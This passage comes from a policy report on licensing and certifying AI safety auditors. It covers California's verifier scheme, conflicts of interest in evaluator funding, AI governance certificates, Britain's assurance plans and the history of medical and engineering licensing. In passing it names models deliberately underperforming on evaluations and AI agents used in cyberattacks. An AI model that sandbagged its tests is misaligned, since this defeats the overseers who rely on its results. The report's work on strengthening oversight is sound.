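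The agency must at least consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system and choose suitable measures, whether its staff have enough technical expertise, how it handles conflicts of interest, and whether it is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may accept payment from those companies at market rates, provided the payment does not depend on the result. Every year it must report its methods and any relevant changes in its funding to the agency and the legislature.

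This is a form of accreditation, and its value depends on what the agency asks applicants to prove. When accreditors assess a chemical laboratory, they commonly send it samples whose contents they know and check whether it reports them correctly. The agency could similarly give applicants a model with a planted fault and check whether they find it. SB 813 would allow that, but the agency could also comply by reading only CVs, method statements and conflict-of-interest policies, which would favour applicants who are good at writing them.

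Several clauses address concerns companies might have about audits. The law does not require any developer to engage an IVO or undergo an audit, and Senator Jerry McNerney calls the scheme voluntary and flexible. The agency should avoid duplicate work where it can, for instance by accepting an audit done for a similar purpose, and should align its criteria with existing auditing standards. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence.

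That last clause is all that remains of the immunity, but developers may still hire designated verifiers because they could show a good report to a jury. This gives developers a better incentive than the 2025 bill, under which they would have wanted the most lenient certifier available, since any certificate gave the same protection. Now a plaintiff's lawyer can argue that the verifier was careless, so a rigorous audit is more useful in court than an easy one.

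McNerney argues for the law on the grounds that companies behave better when competent outsiders are watching. Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), a CalMatters story, quotes his promise that companies will be "evaluated by folks that understand the process". Under a voluntary scheme, this will be true only of developers who volunteer. Those with the most to hide can decline, and customers will object only if they notice the missing report and care about it.

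The agency must also convene working groups on standards, and these must include both AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know how the models work and what a test can show, but they also have an interest in standards that their employers already meet. Including rival companies may help a little, since an engineer from one has reason to object to a rule based on another's practices. They might still all agree on a standard that costs every company little to meet.

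### Auditors who depend on developers

All three laws let the company under audit pay the auditor, and California's laws don't stop it from choosing the auditor too. Illinois and the rules for IVOs both forbid payment that depends on the result, but a more common pressure is the auditor's wish to be hired again. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told CalMatters that evaluators had admitted being careful about what they said because "we want them to let us back in". Rif Saurous of the evaluator METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, as Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reported.

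Many independent assessors are small and so risk depending directly on the companies they assess, according to Tech Policy Press. If an evaluation group with an income of $4 million a year received $1 million of it from one developer, losing that client would cut its income by a quarter and might force it to eliminate several jobs. An accounting firm with revenue of $4 billion would lose only 0.025% of its revenue. The accounting firm has a different conflict of interest, because the same developer may also buy tax advice or consulting from it that is worth far more than the audit.

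METR investigated the Hugging Face incident with about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to The Next Web, and it used a model from the same family as those involved in the attack. Nobody has shown that this changed the findings. But $400,000 is a lot for a non-profit to spend on one inquiry, and an evaluator that refused such help might be unable to examine the newest models at all. It is unclear whether the credits would give METR a financial interest in OpenAI under the Illinois Act.

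*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* is the best available study of the relationships between AI developers and the evaluators of their models. It covers 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its tests. The researchers could trace 519 evaluations cited in the cards, and the developers did 68% of them internally. The same few outside evaluators appeared across companies, and in some cases a developer had funded an evaluator that assessed its models. The study covers only relationships that the parties disclosed, so it may well understate how much evaluators depend on developers.

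Stricter independence rules exclude people with relevant expertise. AB 1405's 12-month rule keeps a researcher who has just left a developer's safety team from auditing the work she was responsible for. She is the person most likely to favour or resent her old colleagues, but she also knows which tests are weak. The field has only one or two thousand people, and many of them have worked for, trained with or lived with someone at one of the few large developers. A rule that excluded every close connection would leave hardly anyone who could do the audit. An accounting firm can easily satisfy such a rule because its partners come from outside the field, but that is also the main reason to doubt their competence.

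### The evaluators' letter and the proposal to license auditors

In September 2026 more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in favour of standards for independent evaluators, Lost Coast Outpost reported. The signatories included a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. That month a new AI evaluation group also held its launch in New York, where McNerney gave the closing speech.

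Larson's theory predicts such a letter, since established evaluators stand to gain from a common standard. Yet a standard of independence would also bind the signatories, some of whom take developers' money or credits, and not all of them sell evaluations. Their motives would be easier to judge from the details of their proposals. For example, a rule that evaluators must publish their funding would burden established evaluators, while a rule that only groups with three years' experience may apply would not.

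That month Governor Gavin Newsom also appointed four experts to advise on questions including whether to embed evaluators inside the companies that build the most powerful AI systems and whether to define what counts as an adequate audit. They were Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, the Stanford professor Rob Reich, the former technology executive Jason Goldman, and the Johns Hopkins professor Gillian Hadfield. Their report, published on 18 November, went considerably further than the laws Newsom had just signed.

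The panel recommended compulsory testing of AI models by independent auditors. The state would license independent verification organisations (IVOs) and could revoke the licence of one that lost its independence or technical expertise. SB 813 already lets the agency write procedures for dropping an IVO, but the panel's proposal would combine that power with compulsory tests. Auditors would then need designation to do the work, whereas under SB 813 it serves only as a recommendation. The licence would belong to the organisation, so an individual evaluator could still join a licensed one without passing a state examination.

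The experts also asked the state to consider assigning auditors to developers instead of letting companies choose their own. This would address the soft pressure on evaluators more directly than any code of conduct, because an evaluator who reported bad news would not have to worry about whether the developer would invite them back. It would also make the state's judgement of competence much more important, since a developer could not replace a poor auditor. Officials also have their own interests. In the week the report appeared, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. A developer in that position might reasonably ask for some separation between the officials who sue it and those who choose its auditor.

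The panel also proposed a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, to fund CalCompute, a public computing service. This fits poorly with the recommendations above. While audits remain voluntary, the surcharge would give developers a reason to buy fewer or cheaper ones. If audits became compulsory, the effect would be smaller, though a company might still prefer the auditor who needed the fewest days.

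Newsom ordered officials to speed up work on the register and the IVO criteria. On 7 December, the day California's legislators returned to Sacramento, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reported on the proposed Assure Act, which would require these auditors and extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to the development of models. If it passes, California will have made audits compulsory, possibly before the agency has decided which auditors are competent to do them.

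## Voluntary certificates in AI governance and auditing

California will ask AI auditors who join its future register to list any certifications they hold, and professional associations already sell several voluntary ones. The main ones come from two associations that began with earlier kinds of compliance work. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) serves people who help organisations follow privacy law, and ISACA serves people who audit and secure computer systems.

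### What the certificates cover and cost

IAPP's Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) certificate is meant for people who manage how an organisation builds or uses AI. IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) divides the syllabus into four parts: what AI is and why it needs governance, the laws and standards that apply to it, how to govern its development, and how to govern its use. According to the answer to one sample question, an AI system is explainable if people can understand its input, output and functioning. IAPP recommends at least 30 hours of study.

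ISACA launched two certificates in 2025. Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) covers AI governance and risk, AI operations, and auditing tools and techniques. Its topics include sampling, evidence collection and testing methods, according to *ISACA Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA)*, a course page from the training company Digicomp. Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM) is for security managers. Its exam covers governance (31%), risk (31%) and controls (38%), according to Open Exam Prep's *100+ Free AAISM Practice Questions*.

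| | AIGP | AAIA | AAISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | IAPP | ISACA | ISACA |
| Exam | 100 multiple-choice questions, about three hours | On a computer, at a test centre or supervised remotely | 90 questions, two and a half hours |
| Price | $799, or $649 for members | Exam fee, plus $50 to apply for the certificate | $599, or $459 for members, plus $50 to apply |
| Prerequisite | None | An audit or accounting credential | One of two security credentials, CISM or CISSP |
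| Renewal | Every two years | Every three years | Every three years |

The AIGP price is from IAPP's *AIGP Exam* page, and the AAISM exam details are from *What Is AAISM?*, a guide by Training Camp, which sells preparation courses. Holders renew all three certificates through continuing education. IAPP's guide gives the AIGP requirement as 20 credits a year, while Training Camp's *AIGP Certification* gives it as 20 every two years.

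It is hard to tell how many people hold these certificates. ISACA gives no number on its pages about its two certificates. AlgeriaTech, a news site, reports fewer than 4,000 AIGP holders worldwide, citing a 2025 IAPP report. But when IAPP launched the exam, it announced that over 4,000 people had signed up for the training, so the site may have confused the two figures. Both figures are far below the more than 100,000 people who have earned CISM, ISACA's general certificate for security managers, since 2002, according to ISACA (2025).

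### Who may take the audit exam

ISACA reserves its AI audit certificate for people who already hold audit or accounting credentials. It accepts two audit credentials, its own Certified Information Systems Auditor (CISA) and the Certified Internal Auditor, and 14 accountancy titles from countries including the United States, Britain, Japan and Nigeria. CISA holders qualify automatically, but holders of the other credentials must also work mainly in IT auditing or advice.

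ISACA has added only accountancy titles to the list of prerequisites. It announced six in a July 2025 press release, *Six additional global credentials now included among prerequisites*, and added more later. An accountant in an IT advisory job can register for the exam without ever having tested a language model. A researcher who has spent five years testing language models for dangerous abilities cannot register, and the most obvious way in is to earn a CISA first, which means buying another ISACA exam.

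ISACA has a reasonable defence of the rule, since it designed the certificate to add knowledge of AI to existing audit skills. Qualified auditors should already know how to collect evidence and stay independent of a client, so the exam can concentrate on AI. But ISACA could also admit researchers and test them on auditing in an extra paper. The rule does researchers little harm as long as the certificate is voluntary. If developers began to require the certificate, accountants would have the advantage in AI auditing that Parkin's theory of exclusion predicts.

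### What frontier evaluators need that the exams leave out

Each certificate could help with a different part of the earlier example, in which a model completed 6 of 20 hacking tasks with ordinary instructions and 13 with better tools and more attempts. An AIGP holder should know which laws apply to the model and who in the company ought to approve its release. Someone with the AAIA could check that the company kept full records of the tests and reported the higher score of 13. The AAISM is most relevant to the safeguards, such as controlling who can use the model and protecting it from theft.

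The syllabuses do not cover how to get from 6 to 13, which takes practice at writing instructions, building tools for the model and noticing when the test itself caused a failure. They also leave out how to tell whether a model is deliberately underperforming, how to design tasks that resemble real attacks, and how to estimate danger from a score. AIGP candidates learn to "perform key activities to assess the AI system", but the exam does not include a system to assess, and a candidate could pass without ever having written any code.

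The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) worked with the Alan Turing Institute, a research centre, to find out what AI auditors need to know, and summarised the results in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). Auditors who examine a company's governance rely more on leadership and strategy skills, while technical assessors need deeper knowledge of complex AI systems. Firms mostly trained auditors themselves because outside courses were expensive and of little practical use. DSIT thought that the AIGP certificate and courses in related fields might supply some of the skills, but found no clear route into the job.

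These gaps matter less for the work most certificate holders probably do. A hospital that buys an AI system to sort referrals needs someone who understands privacy law and will notice if the system gets worse, and the AIGP covers both. Even the Illinois audit largely checks whether a developer followed its own rules, which suits an AAIA holder. But a client may wrongly assume that the same certificate qualifies the holder to judge whether the developer's tests were any good.

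### Evidence that the exams measure competence

IAPP describes its exams as "designed to assess professional competence and experience", but the documents IAPP and ISACA publish about these three certificates report no comparison between exam results and later job performance.

IAPP does disclose how it sets the pass mark. According to its *AIGP Candidate Handbook*, its exam development board decides what level of competence is enough, and a second board approves the decision. This is a sensible way to begin, since a new exam has no past results to draw on, but the pass mark reflects only what a group of experts believe a competent person should know. ISACA does not publish the AAISM pass rate, according to Open Exam Prep, so employers cannot tell whether half the candidates fail or hardly any.

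Accreditation would provide an outside check. IAPP is accredited for its main privacy certificates under ISO 17024, an international standard for bodies that certify people. Training Camp's *IAPP AIGP Certification*, a guide to the 2025 syllabus, reported that the AIGP was not yet accredited because it was still new. An accreditor examines how an association writes, marks and protects an exam. It can catch leaked questions or an arbitrary pass mark, but it does not check how certificate holders do their jobs.

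Checking whether an exam suits a job also requires a definition of the job. IAPP began selling AIGP training in 2023 but did not publish its framework of AI governance roles and skills until 30 September 2026. Casovan's *AI Governance Skills Framework* introduces it by asking who AI governance professionals are. The people who wrote the exam must have had some idea of the work, but until then employers had no detailed IAPP description to compare the exam with.

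Renewal is a weak check on whether a holder's knowledge is current. O*NET OnLine's *Certification* entry, from a US government database of occupations, records that AAIA holders renew through continuing education and never have to retake the exam. Someone who passed in 2025 could still be certified in 2035 by taking courses, even if AI models had changed greatly by then.

### Britain's plan to start with people

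The British government has considered whether to certify people who work in "AI assurance", its term for checking whether AI systems are safe and do what they should. A roadmap published in September 2025 by DSIT, the government's technology department, counted 524 companies in this market and about 12,500 workers, far more than in the AI safety field, because the market includes work on ordinary business systems. DSIT found the quality of the companies' services unclear. It also had doubts about the existing certificates, because their quality was hard to judge and none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body.

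DSIT compared three kinds of scheme that the government could encourage to raise quality. If a firm tests recruitment software for bias, for example, a scheme could certify the tester, certify the testing method, or accredit the firm.

Certifying methods would help customers compare firms, but DSIT thought it premature. The technical standards were new and firms combined methods differently for each client, so a certificate might imply agreement that did not exist. Certification could also be slow and expensive. In cybersecurity, approval under the Common Criteria took six months to a year on average, and many companies gave up because of the cost. Accrediting the firms themselves would also be difficult, because there were few standards to assess them against and their services varied so much.

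DSIT judged that certifying or registering individual professionals had the most potential in the near term, because it would let firms show customers that their staff were qualified and would give newcomers a recognised career path. DSIT also said it would be premature to create a regulator or a binding professional standard straight away.

DSIT's reasoning is not entirely consistent, because if experts have not agreed on a good method for testing an AI system, they will also have trouble agreeing on what to ask a tester in an exam. DSIT's best reply is that people can learn a new method, while a certified process has to be approved again when methods change. That would justify testing general skills such as statistics and programming more than knowledge of any current procedure. Another possibility is to use an existing assurance standard. In *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three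 quality assurance models* (2025), ICAEW, which represents chartered accountants in England and Wales, said that one such standard, ISAE 3000, can already apply to AI assurance, though it left open whether the standard is sufficient. ICAEW's members would gain from that approach because they already know the standard.

In June 2026 the UK government convened a consortium, initially for one year, to lay the foundations of an AI assurance profession. BCS, the professional body for British IT workers, leads the consortium. Its founding members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. The first-year tasks in BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* include a framework of skills and a voluntary code of ethics, with a professional register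 as "a likely mechanism" for showing who follows the code. Certification would come later and probably begin with AI auditors, according to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) by techUK, the trade association that leads the consortium's industry group.

techUK's *One year on* (2026) reported that by September the consortium was still working on the code and the framework. The National Physical Laboratory, which maintains Britain's measurement standards, had also launched a Centre for AI Measurement to develop better ways of testing systems. The centre may matter more than the code, because an examiner cannot mark a candidate's test of a model without an agreed way to tell good tests from bad ones. UKAS is developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies' AI management systems, so the government's choice has not ended work on the other options.

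The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025), a report on the same market, describes professionalising as taking on "professional qualities", usually training or certification and sometimes a code of conduct or a membership body. This description leaves out control over who may do the work, an omission the sociologists discussed earlier would notice. The consortium's plans also leave it out, since everything it has proposed so far is voluntary.

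### How a voluntary certificate becomes compulsory

A certificate can become a condition of work without a licensing law if enough buyers or employers require it. Government purchasing is the clearest route, and ISACA already benefits from one such programme. Under CMMC, the American defence department is phasing in cybersecurity requirements for its suppliers over three years. The contract rule took effect on 10 November 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ISACA Named Global Credentialing Authority for DoD’s CMMC Program*. That article says suppliers will need an ISACA credential, but ISACA's *Association takes on leading role in worldwide cybersecurity certification initiative* and DefenseScoop both describe a narrower role for ISACA, as the only body that certifies the programme's assessors and instructors.

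Assessors are obliged to hold the certificate indirectly, through the contracts their clients want. A manufacturer seeking a defence contract that requires an outside security assessment has to hire a certified assessor, who must have passed ISACA's exam. An equally good specialist without the certificate may still advise the manufacturer but cannot do the required assessment. A government that buys AI systems could write a similar rule for AI audits.

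Job requirements create demand for certificates more directly. In 2024 the US defence department approved CISM for use in its qualification system for cyber staff, which makes the certificate valuable to anyone who wants those jobs. Training Camp reports that the newer AAISM is not yet in this system. In Britain, the Engineering Council reports that BCS recommends making professional registration an essential condition for all public-sector technology jobs. BCS, which is leading work on a voluntary register, also wants the government to require AI practitioners to register, ideally as chartered professionals, a status that BCS awards. In a survey BCS cited, 82% of respondents wanted IT professionals in high-impact AI roles to register, but only half thought an independent body such as BCS should be responsible for standards.

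Insurance could have the same effect through price. Suppose an insurer charges an AI company £200,000 a year for cover, but £150,000 if a certified auditor has checked its systems. An uncertified auditor who charges £20,000 less than her certified rival would still cost the company £30,000 more overall, so she would lose the work even if she were the better auditor. techUK says that insurers are beginning to consider assurance when they decide on cover, and that investors and procurement teams are asking for it too. But it does not name an insurer that requires a particular certificate, and many of its members sell assurance, so its statement is better evidence of growing interest than of an existing rule.

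A law can also create demand for a certificate without naming one. A developer that must choose a competent auditor under the Illinois Act might pick an AAIA holder because the certificate is easy to show to the attorney general. If other developers did the same, they could still stop requiring the certificate more easily than a state could repeal a licensing law, though each would hesitate to be the first.

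### The issuers' case for acting early

IAPP argued for early professionalization while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, on the grounds that rules achieve nothing without people to apply them and that training these people only after the laws take effect is too late. It cited the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which led many organisations to appoint someone qualified to oversee compliance. Demand for privacy specialists rose sharply, and companies were still catching up long after the law came into force. IAPP expected AI governance to require hundreds of thousands of professionals, and wanted lawmakers to recognise credentials as part of the solution.

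ISACA's chief executive, Erik Prusch, makes a similar argument from his experience as finance chief of a technology company when Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that tightened financial reporting after Enron. Companies took several years to work out what the law required. In *ISACA CEO says AI compliance will be like 'SOX on steroids'* (Shepherd, 2026), Prusch said companies would have to do the same amount of work on AI five or even ten times faster, and without settled rules.

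Both associations earn money if people believe them. A nonmember who takes the AIGP pays IAPP $1,049 for the exam and the first two years' maintenance. Training and the official textbook, which IAPP's *AI Governance* store page lists at $95, are extra. If 100,000 people paid the $1,049, IAPP would receive about $105 million. ISACA sells review courses, manuals and practice questions for its exams, and it keeps adding certificates. ISACA's *New AAIR credential equips IT risk professionals* announced a certificate in AI risk, open only to people who already hold one of 25 other certificates, several of them ISACA's own. *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow* (Maundrill, 2026) reported in October 2026 that ISACA was adding another certificate, in AI governance.

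Their forecast of new laws has nevertheless proved right, and companies that must obey those laws need trained staff. The case for certificates is weaker. IAPP's privacy example shows that there were too few specialists, but it offers no evidence that certified specialists kept personal data safer than uncertified ones. Prusch's point about unsettled rules also counts against early certification, because an association that doesn't yet know what the law will require has to guess what to put in the exam. The associations could offer training now and wait to sell certificates until they can test people on the work, although they would give up the exam fees in the meantime.

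## How medicine, engineering and software settled who may practise

In the United States, nobody may practise medicine without a licence. States license engineers too, but most engineers work for companies and don't need a licence. Software engineers had their own licensing examination from 2013 to 2019, but hardly anyone took it.

### How American medicine became hard to enter

Becoming a doctor in the United States was easy for much of the nineteenth century. *Shut Down and Shut Out* (Moehling, Niemesh and Thomasson, 2019) reports that most states let anyone with a diploma from a chartered medical school practise, and that charters were simple to obtain. The teachers often owned the school and lived on its fees, so they had a financial reason to admit more students. Until the 1870s even Harvard took anyone who could pay. It taught them for two terms of four months and passed those who got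 through five of nine oral quizzes, each lasting five minutes.

Reform began inside the better medical schools. Harvard lengthened its terms and added laboratory work, and in 1893 Johns Hopkins began to require a bachelor's degree for admission. States were meanwhile reviving their licensing boards, but in 1900 only 22 states required both a diploma and an examination, and six accepted any diploma.

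The American Medical Association (AMA) gave the boards a stricter standard to enforce. It set up a Council on Medical Education in 1904, surveyed the schools in 1906 and then graded them A (acceptable), B (needing improvement) or C (needing complete reorganisation). The AMA had no power to close a school, but by 1914, 31 states refused to license graduates of C-rated schools. Few students would pay for a diploma that did not let them practise, so state law had given a private association control over which schools could survive.

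In 1908 the AMA's council suggested that the Carnegie Foundation, an educational charity, conduct its own study. The foundation chose Abraham Flexner, an educator who was not a doctor. A council member always accompanied him on his visits to 155 schools, according to the AAO-HNS Bulletin (2014), so the inquiry was less independent than it looked.

In his introduction to Flexner's *Medical Education in the United States and Canada* (1910), the foundation's president, Henry Pritchett, complained of "an enormous over-production of uneducated and ill trained medical practitioners". He was complaining both that doctors were badly trained and that there were too many of them. Flexner had strong evidence of poor training. On numbers, he pointed out that the United States had one doctor for every 568 people while Germany had one for every 2,000, a comparison that doctors who simply wanted fewer competitors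 would have welcomed.

Flexner also showed why many schools could not improve. He calculated that the five science departments of a school with 125 students needed at least $50,000 a year, but fees of $150 a student would bring in only $18,750. Nearly half of all the schools had a total income below $10,000. Once medicine depended on laboratories, a school needed the support of a university or a rich donor. Pritchett thought the argument that cheap schools gave poor boys a chance was an excuse for bad schools.

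*Medical Education in the United States*, a 1918 editorial in the AMA's journal, reports that the number of medical schools fell from 162 in 1904 to 90 in 1918, and the number of graduates from 5,747 to 2,670 a year. Only four schools required any college work for admission in 1904, but 83 did by 1918. The editorial attributes the drop in schools largely to mergers. By 1923 about 80 were left. More than a third of the schools open in 1894 had already closed by 1910, the year Flexner published the report that is often credited with the decline or blamed for it.

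Most of the selection of doctors happened at admission to medical school. Between 1926 and 1941, schools accepted about 60% of applicants, while around 96% of candidates passed the licensing examination, according to figures cited in Law and Kim's *Specialization and Regulation* (2004). They argue that schools protected their reputations by rejecting people who were unlikely to get a licence. AI safety already has similar selection at entry to training, since its best-known fellowship rejects about 94% of applicants, though no examination follows.

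### Women and Black students lost places

The reforms kept out many people who would have made good doctors. Women made up 6% of American doctors in 1900 and 4% in 1940. Their number rose only from 7,387 to 7,708, while the profession grew by more than 30,000.

Moehling and her colleagues assembled records of every medical school from 1893 to 1940 to find out why. One reason was that the schools women attended were more likely to close. Among schools where women had made up at least a fifth of the students, 78% were gone by 1920, compared with 58% of the others. This difference disappears after controlling for the schools' size, wealth and rigour. Women had mostly attended small, poor schools, which could not afford laboratories.

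The schools that survived also took fewer women. After a school began to require two years of college, women's share of its students fell by about two percentage points, from an average of 4.6%. A nationwide trend is an unlikely explanation, because schools introduced the requirement in different years and the researchers could compare those that had it with those that did not yet.

A shortage of qualified women is also an unlikely explanation. At the University of Michigan in the mid-1920s, 85% of the women arrived with a bachelor's degree, compared with 44% of the men, and the women earned better grades. Northwestern University admitted four women a year because students dissected bodies in teams of four and it considered mixed teams unseemly. Moehling and colleagues suspect that schools were freer to discriminate once their competitors had closed, but could not test this directly because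 they did not know who had applied.

An earlier study by the economists Law and Marks found that state licensing rules made no difference to the number of women doctors. Moehling and her colleagues reply that many schools adopted the requirements before their states did, so a study based on the dates of the laws misses much of the effect. By 1940 every school had the requirements, though several states still did not. A study of AI safety credentials that looks only at statutes could make the same mistake, since employers and fellowships may have started excluding people years earlier.

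Black students lost even more. Of the seven Black medical schools open in 1910, Flexner thought only Howard and Meharry should continue, and the other five had closed by 1923. Few other schools would take Black students, and until the 1960s Black medical schools trained nearly all of the country's Black doctors, according to *Projected Estimates of African American Medical Graduates* (Campbell, Corral and colleagues, 2020).

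Campbell and colleagues estimated that the five schools would have trained 27,773 to 35,315 more doctors by 2019 if they had stayed open. For the lower figure, they assumed that each school's graduating class would have grown by 0.9 students a year until it reached 100, roughly as Howard's and Meharry's did after 1930. The higher figure is based on the faster growth of Morehouse, a Black medical school that opened much later.

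These assumptions are generous. The five schools had produced only about 800 graduates in total, and the most productive school averaged 11 a year. They were short of money before Flexner arrived, and enrolment had begun to fall by 1906, when medical schools started to require a high-school diploma. If just the two schools still operating in 1912 had survived, the estimate drops to between 10,587 and 13,403, and some of those graduates would not have been Black. Even the lower estimate is a very large loss for a group that other schools excluded.

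The closures cannot fully explain why so few American doctors are Black men. *The Disappearance of Black Men From Medicine* (Webb-Detiege, 2024) reports that Black men made up 2.7% of American doctors in 1940 and 2.6% in 2018. By 2018, other medical schools had been open to them for decades. A badly designed entry rule can do damage that outlasts it, but here it is hard to separate the rule's effects from those of segregation at the time.

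### Better doctors or fewer doctors

Americans became healthier during this period, but three things changed at once: medical science improved, the average doctor was better trained, and there were fewer doctors for each patient. The AMA could claim credit for the training but not for the discovery of antiseptics, and a shortage of doctors would normally be bad for patients.

Law and Kim tried to separate these effects by comparing states whose licensing rules became stricter at different times. They gave each state one point for each of seven requirements it imposed, such as an examination or a four-year degree, and compared the scores with death rates in 1900, 1910, 1920 and 1930. A discovery that reached every state would not by itself make death rates differ between strict and lenient states.

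States with stricter licensing had fewer deaths among infants and women in childbirth, and fewer from appendicitis, though their overall death rates were no lower. A skilled doctor could have made a difference in these cases at the time. Even the best doctors could do little about cancer, and cancer deaths did not fall with stricter licensing. Appendicitis is the most persuasive example because it strikes more or less at random and has little to do with diet or clean water. Diabetes fits the pattern less well, because stricter licensing did not reduce deaths from it, although doctors had an effective treatment in insulin from 1922.

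In the same calculation, states with fewer doctors per head had more deaths from appendicitis and diabetes when licensing rules were held constant. Strict rules therefore helped patients who could find a doctor and probably harmed some who could not. The two requirements that reduced the number of doctors were the four-year medical degree and two years of college beforehand. Those were also the ones most likely to improve training, so a state could not easily have had better-trained doctors without having fewer of them.

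In *Medical School Closures, Market Adjustment, and Mortality in the Flexner Report Era*, Clay, Miller and colleagues (2025) measured each American county's exposure to medical school closures within 300 miles. The closures reduced the number of doctors per head by 4%, but infant mortality fell by 8% and other mortality by 4%. A shortage of doctors alone should not have lowered mortality, so the most likely explanation is that some of the missing doctors had been harming their patients.

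The fall in deaths after infancy is surprisingly large for a time when doctors could cure so little, and Law and Kim found no effect on overall mortality. Places that lost medical schools may also have been changing in other ways. But both studies suggest that keeping out badly trained doctors helped patients, at least infants.

Neither study shows that excluding women contributed to the gain, and the Michigan grades suggest that it did not. The evidence on whether doctors gained is mixed. Law and Kim found in 2004 that stricter licensing had not raised doctors' incomes, but Moehling and her colleagues say the version published in 2005 found an increase relative to other occupations. Licensing also exposed doctors to more malpractice cases in the appeal courts. Law and Kim think this happened because clearer standards made it easier for patients to prove that a doctor had fallen short.

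### Engineering after the New London explosion

On 18 March 1937, gas exploded under a school in New London, in the East Texas oilfield, and killed almost 300 people, most of them children. School officials had recently approved a connection to a local company's waste-gas line, a common way to save money in the area, according to NOAA (2015), an American government science agency. Nobody could smell the gas as it built up in the basement.

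The explosion led to two new laws, as ASCE Texas Section's *Catalysts for Regulation and Licensure in Engineering in the United States* recounts. One required suppliers to add a strong-smelling chemical to natural gas so that people would notice leaks. The other banned practising engineering in Texas without a licence. The public partly blamed poor engineering for the explosion, according to SNAC's archival record *Texas. Board of Professional Engineers*.

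The chemical dealt directly with the cause of the disaster. Licensing engineers would have helped only if the officials had consulted one about the gas connection and he had talked them out of it. The new law also didn't require engineers to pass a test. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors judged applicants by their education and experience until 1992, 55 years after the explosion. Texas introduced examinations then because other states were reluctant to accept engineers who had never taken one.

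Disasters explain the timing of some of these laws better than they explain why every state passed one. California began to register civil engineers after a dam collapsed, and Texas acted after the New London school explosion. But 40 states licensed some or all engineers by 1937, and the rest had followed by 1950. It is unlikely that each of them had a disaster first. Engineers' associations wanted licensing, and Law and Kim found that states with more engineers per head tended to adopt it sooner.

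### The exemption for engineers in industry

Most American engineers have never needed a licence, because the laws exempt many who work for an employer. Texas exempted the employees of private industry in 1965. According to the state board's history, industry sought the change because it considered the licence unnecessarily restrictive. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) says that other states may have had to include the exemption to get a licensing law passed at all.

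*The Texas Engineering Practice Act*, as amended in 2019, exempts a company's staff from licensing when they research, develop, design or make the company's own products, which explicitly include computer software. The exemption does not cover people who offer engineering services to the public. The state engineering board may still require a licensed engineer to approve certain products if this is necessary for public safety. An exempt employee who claims to be legally qualified as an engineer loses the exemption for ten years.

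If a state copied this arrangement for AI safety, a researcher who tests her own company's models for dangerous abilities would need no licence, because she would be working on its product, but an independent evaluator who sold the same test to several companies would need one. Developers carried out about two-thirds of the evaluations that researchers traced in published system cards, so the law would exempt most of the work. It would also exempt decisions about how to train a model and whether to release it, and would apply mainly to the outsiders who check developers' work.

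A serious argument for the exemption is that a company with 500 engineers, unlike a householder, has managers who can judge an engineer's calculations, and it pays if the product fails. The mechanical engineers' society ASME (2014) supports the exemption for companies that are properly insured and have adequate procedures, arguing that they have a stake in the safety of their products. As early as the Progressive Era, a trade magazine quoted by Law and Kim called the employer "the final judge" of how to spend his money, and often a competent one.

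The weakness of the argument is that a gas company's mistakes can harm people who live near its pipes. In September 2018, high-pressure gas entered a low-pressure network in the Merrimack Valley in Massachusetts, and the explosions and fires damaged 131 buildings, according to the NTSB's *Natural Gas Distribution System Project Development and Review* (2018). The NTSB, which investigates transport and pipeline accidents, found that the gas company's review of its plans had missed serious omissions. It recommended that 31 states end their exemption for gas utilities. One of its officials complained in a CBS News report that every state requires a licence to cut hair, but most let people design a gas system without an engineering degree.

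Massachusetts ended its licensing exemption for utilities after the Merrimack Valley explosions. Boykin, writing for NSPE, urged other states to do the same, and NSPE wants to abolish all such exemptions. It represents licensed engineers, who would get more work without the exemptions, but it concedes that licensing every engineer would not prevent every accident. Nobody has shown that a licensed engineer would have caught the fault in the Merrimack Valley, though someone whose licence was at risk would have had a strong reason to look for it.

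Insurance is a weaker safeguard for AI companies than for ordinary manufacturers. A boiler maker and its insurer can compensate ten people injured by a faulty boiler, but no company could pay for the damage from an epidemic that its model helped someone start. The threat of having to pay would therefore not make an AI company careful enough.

### Software engineers and the licence few of them wanted

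In 1998 Texas became the first state to license software engineers. At first they could qualify on experience alone. The state ended that route in 2006, but there was still no examination in software, so candidates had to pass one in another branch of engineering.

NSPE, the Texas board and two bodies of the IEEE, an international association of electrical and computer engineers, set out to create a licensing examination for software engineers, as NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) describes. They worked with NCEES, the council of state boards that sets the national engineering examinations. Ten state boards wrote in support, according to C+S Engineer Media's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*, and candidates first sat the examination in 2013.

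The software examination had 81 candidates over its first five annual sittings. In April 2017, 15 people took it for the first time, while 55 took the naval architecture examination and 317 took the chemical engineering examination. NCEES automatically reviews any examination with fewer than 50 new candidates in two consecutive sittings. In February 2018, its board decided to withdraw the software examination after April 2019.

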